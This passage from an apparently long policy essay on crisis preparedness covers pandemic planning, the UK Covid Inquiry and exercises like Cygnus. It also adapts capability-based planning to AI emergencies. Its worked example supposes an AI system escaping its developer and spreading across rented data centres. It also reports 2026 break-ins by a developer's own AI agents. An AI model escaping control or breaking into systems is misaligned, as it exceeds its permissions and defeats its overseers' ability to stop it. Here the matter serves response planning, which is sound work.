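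The relation disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their preferred death estimates with those of WHO or The Economist. Many poor countries do not record most deaths, so modellers have to estimate them, and for countries with low scores the preferred estimates were often two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets rely too heavily on official COVID-19 counts, which miss many deaths where testing is poor. That may be right, but a relation that depends on one model's estimates for the countries with the worst data is weak evidence. Three members of the team also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the index.

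*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relation weakened when the study analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant within either group. High scores may therefore largely reflect wealth and better governance. The sample leaves out most poor countries, where a laboratory or an emergency plan might make more difference.

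### Why the two studies disagree

Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age, as did the Lancet study, and both took their COVID-19 estimates from the same institute in Seattle. They differ in what they counted and in how many other factors they adjusted for.

Bollyky and colleagues split the death toll into two parts:

deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

If preparedness lowered both infections and deaths per infection by 10%, total deaths would fall by 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A study that tests the two separately could miss both small effects, while one that tests total deaths might detect the larger combined effect. Also, if a model mistakenly doubles its estimate of infections, its estimate of deaths per infection is halved, but total deaths do not change.

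The Lancet study also adjusted for more national differences, including body weight, smoking and population density, when it tested for a link with preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for age and income in their main analysis, so their result is more likely to reflect other advantages of well-prepared countries. The Lancet study's extra adjustments may have removed some of the benefit of good public health.

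Neither study measures coordination. The GHS Index relies on public documents, which can show that a country has a plan or an operations centre but not whether its health and interior ministries communicate. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant relation between excess deaths and the scores for emergency operations or for exercising plans. These activities may not help, or the scores may measure them badly. The second explanation is plausible because the United States scored zero for exercising plans, even though its federal and state agencies had run a large influenza exercise in the year the index appeared.

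### Measuring how long coordination takes

A better test would follow a real warning through the system and record the time at each step. The examples in the table come from events described in this and earlier sections.

| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Someone recognises the problem | Those who can act or are at risk have a usable report | 9 days for Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip |
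| Convene | The report arrives | People with the necessary authority and resources meet | 7 days from South Korea's first COVID-19 case to its meeting with test makers |
| Decide | They meet | Someone issues a decision | 8 days from the first WHO committee meeting on COVID-19 to the declaration |
| Act | The decision | The measure takes effect | 4 days from the announcement of Wales's 2020 firebreak to its start |

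Timing each stage of a response separately shows where to spend money. If reports arrive within an hour but ministers take a week to meet, better surveillance will not help much. Health agencies already use a similar method, called 7-1-7. It gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. A 2023 study of 41 outbreaks in five countries found that 71% met the notification target but only 49% met the response target, and 27% met all three.

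Delays can be compared only if they are measured from a comparable moment. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested preparedness scores against the time each country took to find its first COVID-19 case, counting from 31 December 2019. But a country with few travellers from China might have had no case to find for weeks, so a long delay could mean good luck instead of poor detection. It is fairer to measure from the start of the local outbreak or break-in, which investigators can usually estimate afterwards. This also stops an organisation from improving its record by being slow to admit that it has noticed a problem.

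A fast response can still be a bad one, so reviewers would also need to record whether the right people were at the meeting and whether the decision had to be reversed. Otherwise, officials would learn to hold quick meetings that settle nothing.

Large emergencies are also too rare to provide enough measurements of capacity, but an unannounced call to a duty officer at three in the morning costs almost nothing and can be made every month. A body that answers only half of these calls in time has a 12.5% chance of passing three in a row (0.5³) but less than a 1% chance of passing seven. The results would give ministers something to report in a year without an emergency, and a staff cut might show up as slower answers within months.

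The same test would work for AI companies. Mengesha warns that they might file detailed response plans that they cannot carry out or do not intend to. A regulator could check by calling the number in the plan and timing how long it takes to reach an engineer who is allowed to stop the model.

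## Planning and rehearsing for crises that cannot be predicted

Even a quick response needs a plan that fits the crisis, and in January 2020 Britain did not have one. Its only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### A plan for influenza

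Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. For Britain's 2020 population, that meant 837,500 deaths. The strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. When officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale.

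The national risk assessment of 2019 contained two scenarios for infectious diseases:

| Scenario | Deaths | Other people harmed | Control measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million | Left out of the estimate |
| New infectious disease, based on SARS | 200 | 2,000 | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times as many as in the second scenario and about a quarter as many as in the first. Stopping it required using small-outbreak methods, such as contact tracing, on the scale of the large outbreak. Officials had relied on contact tracing for a few thousand cases but had never considered it for millions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) adds that nobody had ever properly tested the government's strategy, which it abandoned without trying to adapt.

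Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the Inquiry that no government could plan for everything and that her unit lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses described COVID-19 as too unlikely to foresee. Hallett rejects this second defence because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous. She accepts that influenza was the greatest known threat and that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully ready for COVID-19, but she criticises the planning for influenza for crowding out everything else.

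The government was short of planning staff, as its diversion of planners to Brexit showed. But adding one more scenario, a coronavirus that spreads as easily as influenza, would have taken a small team some months. By comparison, the government expects to spend more than £376 billion on the pandemic.

### Ranking risks or building capabilities

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact. Suppose officials put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic at 2% and the chance of a SARS-like outbreak at 5%. Using the death tolls in the table, they would expect an average of 16,400 deaths a year from the first and 10 from the second. A coronavirus pandemic with 225,000 deaths and a yearly chance of 1% would average 2,250 deaths a year, far more than the SARS-like outbreak, but officials can't rank it if nobody has listed it as a scenario.

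Likelihood estimates for rare or new events are also little better than guesses. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the British method in 2021 and advised the government not to let likelihood drive its priorities. It suggested looking at impact and at what the country could do about each risk.

Planners can instead ask which capabilities would help in many different crises. A stockpile of influenza drugs helps against one disease, while a laboratory network that can quickly expand its testing helps against influenza, SARS or a new virus. A government can build the network without first agreeing on which disease will come next. Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that it was impossible to keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some general capabilities were useful in all of them.

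Planners still need good scenarios. Officials who think only about influenza when they list the capabilities they need will leave out mass contact tracing. British officials believed that their influenza plan was flexible, and had the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything", but planners can only know that a capability is flexible once someone has tried it on a different problem.

### Applying the method to AI

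*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach, which defence planners have used for decades, to AI emergencies. It covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological attacks and cyber attacks.

For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. For cyber attacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. One combination is an accident caused by a widely available system acting on its own. If several scenarios fit a combination, they use the most severe.

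The slots make planners consider cases they might otherwise overlook. When the US government drew up 15 scenarios for its own list of capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of them were about terrorism. Choosing the features still takes judgement, but readers can see which ones were chosen and dispute them.

Each capability consists of an action and a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means stopping a model that people are already using. The full list has 65 such pairs. For each pair and each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

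- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 for no noticeable difference to 3 for changing the course of the crisis. Side effects (X) run from 1 for ordinary drawbacks to 3 for harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human survival.

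Timing can change all these answers, since cutting off an AI agent in its first hour is very different from doing so a week later. Raters therefore judge a capability at the earliest point when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it could still reach its target.

A government then picks a decision rule. A capability's result under that rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

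| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | E is 3 and X is at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | E is at least 2 and X is 1 |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and E is at least 2 |
| Worst-case | It is necessary, E is at least 2 and S is 3 |

"No-regret" is a generous name, because a capability can pass with a side-effects score of 2, and a government might well regret those effects.

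### A small worked example

This example uses three invented scenarios. In the first, criminals use an AI agent to attack hospital computers (severity 1). In the second, someone uses a stolen model to make a pathogen that causes a global catastrophe (severity 2). In the third, an AI system escapes its developer, spreads across rented data centres and threatens human survival (severity 3). A government is considering three capabilities.

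| Capability | Hospital attack | Pathogen | Escaped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the responsible agencies together | E 2, X 1, not necessary | E 2, X 1, necessary | E 2, X 1, not necessary |
| Order data centres to cut off a customer | E 2, X 3, not necessary | Not applicable | E 3, X 2, necessary |
| Distribute emergency medical supplies | E 2, X 1, necessary | E 3, X 1, necessary | Not applicable |

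Calling the agencies together meets the no-regret rule in all three scenarios, distributing supplies meets it in two, and the cut-off order meets it in one. The cut-off order fails in the hospital attack because the criminals in this example have hijacked an account that other hospitals also need.

Under the worst-case rule, only the escaped AI system counts. Medical supplies don't apply to that scenario, and calling the agencies together fails because the raters thought the developer and the data centres could act without a meeting. Only the cut-off order passes. A government that can afford only one capability would therefore choose calling the agencies together under the first rule and the cut-off order under the worst-case rule.

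This result would change if the raters decided that no data centre would act until the agencies had agreed. Calling the agencies together would then become necessary and would also pass the worst-case rule. That rule sets no limit on side effects, so a nationwide internet shutdown could pass it.

The answer on whether a government could improvise helps to decide what to prepare now, but none of the rules uses it. Officials can use a list of phone numbers to call a meeting, but a cut-off order may need a new law.

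### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could start with coordination before deciding how cautious to be.

The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five accept an effectiveness score of 2, so a capability that helps somewhat in nearly every scenario does well under most of them. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use passed in 32%. Raters also had to assume that the later steps a capability relies on would be available. They therefore credited a meeting of agencies as if the agencies could then act, which real agencies often can't.

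In the pilot, a government could readily improvise only one of the 13 capabilities, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them at once. If each of those 12 independently has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them are ready is only 28% (0.9¹²). Requiring all 12 is probably too strict, because a response that lacks one capability usually works less well rather than failing completely.

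The evidence behind these results is thin. At most two people rated each capability, and they belonged to the team that designed the method and collected the scenarios. The pilot covered 364 of 1,820 combinations, based on the 28 scenarios the paper uses for its full matrix. Many of the measures have never been tried, so the ratings are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold strongly to the rankings.

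The main practical advice is to name a lead body for each kind of crisis and check which companies and foreign regulators that body could call on. This is worth doing even if the rankings turn out to be wrong, because it takes few resources and Britain's and America's troubles in 2020 support it better than the pilot does.

### Britain's assessment of its own capabilities

The British government already assesses its capabilities for other emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a separate "red team" challenged the findings, as Hallett had recommended for emergency planning generally.

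The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which of the 23 capabilities did badly. It also still tests each one against a "reasonable worst case", the same kind of scenario that misled planners before 2020. The Cabinet Office says its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, and that it is reviewing its method to consider several scenarios for each risk. Changes will start in 2027, six years after the engineers recommended them.

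The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk that builds up over years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this leaves the National Capabilities Assessment as Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. The 23 capabilities would presumably help with an AI-enabled cyber attack on a power company. But if none of the worst-case scenarios includes an AI agent spreading across data centres, the assessment cannot show whether anyone could cut it off.

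Hallett also wanted an independent body, established in law, to advise on preparedness. The government chose to convene panels of outside experts instead. The panels will examine plans for the most significant risks, according to *UK Resilience Academy*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026). Panels are quicker to set up, but ministers who dislike their findings can stop convening them.

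### Filing plans in advance

A list of government capabilities covers only part of an AI emergency, because developers and cloud providers control much of the response. The registry that Mengesha proposed in his earlier paper on frontier developers, the Scenario Response Registry, would bring their plans together. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios.
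2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a dated plan in a standard format. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and overlaps.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Suppose the scenario is an AI agent spreading across rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to suspend the account within an hour. The cloud provider plans to wait for a court order, and the agency that could seek one plans to wait for a report from the developer. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but together they leave the agent running for at least a day. Someone who read all three could spot the problem in a few minutes.

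Companies might file impressive plans that they don't intend to follow. Mengesha's proposed forfeitable bond would discourage this only if outsiders could tell that a company's trigger had been met. In the incidents of 2026, the developers held most of that evidence. Regular drills, such as the unannounced calls described earlier, are a better check because they don't depend on a real emergency or on the company's own records.

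Secrecy is another obstacle, since a detailed plan could help attackers or competitors. Mengesha suggests sharing the scenarios widely and the plans only with those who need them. That is reasonable for technical details, but too much secrecy would leave the organizations that have to respond unprepared. England's local councils had a role in any pandemic response, yet their national association did not learn of a 2016 exercise on MERS until 2022.

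The most serious objection is that officials may treat a filed plan as proof of readiness, as British ministers did with the influenza strategy. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and recommends regular reviews. He also argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, even without a way to force companies to comply. This is true if people keep testing the plans, but a registry of untested plans could be worse than none, because it would give ministers a reason to stop worrying.

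A basic programme of planning and rehearsal would need only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. One country could start it alone, provided that its format was compatible with formats that other countries might adopt.

### Whether response planning takes effort from prevention

Response planning uses money and experts that could have gone into making AI systems safer, and the same few people often have the skills for both. Critics can also argue that developers will take more risks if they expect a government to rescue them.

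Mengesha accepts that prevention comes first where human survival is at stake. His argument is about where the next dollar does the most good, given that safeguards sometimes fail. A safeguard that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent trials (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Whether prevention or response planning is the better use of a budget depends on the chance of a crisis and the loss it would cause. Suppose the chance is 10% a year and the loss would be $100 billion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If the same budget could either lower the chance to 9% or reduce the loss by a fifth, prevention would save an average of $1 billion a year and response planning $2 billion. If the chance were only 2%, lowering it by one percentage point would still save $1 billion a year, but reducing the loss by a fifth would save only $0.4 billion. Response planning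 is therefore worth most when crises are fairly likely and people can still limit the damage, and worth nothing if nobody can limit it.

The break-ins of 2026 were of the first kind, since agents caused repeated incidents and people stopped them. The case for spending on prevention is strongest for a system that no one can stop, but the loss-of-control plans described earlier might still help before a system reaches that point.

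Britain's pandemic planning had the opposite imbalance. Officials prepared to cope with mass illness and gave too little thought to preventing it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, considered this a bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but Hallett agrees that it was a serious flaw. A contact tracing system responds to the first thousand cases and also prevents the next million. Similarly, the power to cut an AI agent off from its servers helps respond to one break-in and prevents others.

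### What exercises found before COVID-19

In February 2016, English health officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before and drew up 12 actions. These included a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the comparison.

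Exercise Cygnus followed in October. More than 950 people took part over three days, which included four simulated meetings of COBR. In the scenario, an influenza pandemic was in its seventh week and would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

Ministers met to discuss pandemic readiness in February 2017, but the minutes don't mention that conclusion. The ministers did ask officials to consider a wider range of scenarios and more radical measures against transmission. Officials set up a board to do this work, but its plan left out both, and the ministerial committee never met again. Even so, Hancock told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

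Some of the board's work was useful, including a draft pandemic influenza bill that helped the government write the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020. Officials were best at finishing work that fitted their existing plan.

The United States ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion in August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and officials forecast that it would kill 586,000 Americans. The exercise revealed three problems that recurred seven months later in the COVID-19 pandemic: participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states struggled to find out what equipment they could get, and cities made different decisions about closing schools.

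The health department had finished a draft report by October 2019, which left little time to act on it. The White House later cited an executive order on better influenza vaccines as part of its response to the exercise. The order addressed the disease in the scenario, but the confusion over who was in charge would have mattered for any disease.

### Exercise Pegasus and AI exercises

Britain held Exercise Pegasus over three main days in autumn 2025. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. It involved national and devolved governments, local emergency planners, businesses, charities and academics. Officials tested a new tool for estimating how many people a crisis would hit especially hard. Two experts who reviewed 12 earlier exercises for the Inquiry found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

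The government used the first findings in a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. In July it still aimed to complete the full report in winter 2026, about a year after the main exercise days. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise's completion and an action plan within six. The government may count later work as part of the exercise, but hospitals need to hear about faults sooner so they can fix them.

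Whether the UK Government carries out recommendations will be a better measure of progress than how many documents it publishes. In July 2025 it listed nine publications, one of them a website, to show its determination to improve resilience. Hallett had criticised earlier governments for concentrating on exercises and reports instead of carrying out the recommendations.

Exercises on AI emergencies are newer. CISA held two with AI companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it used the results to publish a playbook on what companies should share after an AI-related cyber incident. The playbook is voluntary and deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, so it is less useful when the attackers are a developer's own AI agents, as they were in the Hugging Face breach.

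In a different exercise, which RAND described in 2025, players acted as senior US security officials after a wave of AI-driven cyber attacks with no clear culprit. They found it hard to choose a response without knowing whether a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own was behind the attacks. OpenAI and Hugging Face faced a smaller version of the same problem in July 2026. Exercises like RAND's can reveal what information officials would lack, but they cannot show that a real agency would get it in time.

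### What makes an exercise informative

An exercise is informative if the players can fail at the task that matters. Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a pandemic, so the players could not try to stop the virus early on. An AI exercise that begins with a confirmed report from the developer has the same flaw, because the agencies don't have to find out whose AI agent is involved.

The people who would make the decisions in a real crisis also have to take part in exercises. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary in 2016, told the Inquiry that during Cygnus he refused to approve a plan that would have taken very ill patients out of intensive care. An official playing his part might have agreed, and the planners would not have learned that a minister would reject a decision their plan depended on. It is just as important to include the people who carry out the decisions, but only eight of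 the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales, which are partnerships of local emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus.

Organisers should also take away something the team relies on, without warning, because in most emergencies something fails. They could switch off the email system halfway through, tell the players that the head of the response is in hospital, or, in an AI exercise, make one of the reports on screen false.

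Each finding then needs a named owner, a deadline and a second test. The action from Alice could have read, "The head of health protection will present a quarantine plan by 1 June, and we will test it with 500 imaginary contacts in September." A minister could then have checked after the deadline whether the plan existed.

Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. If a fifth of staff leave each year, as in the earlier example, about half of those who took part in one exercise will have left by the next one three years later. AI agencies may need exercises more often, because AI systems can change a great deal within a few months. They could run a small drill every few months and keep large exercises for problems that need ministers and several companies at once.
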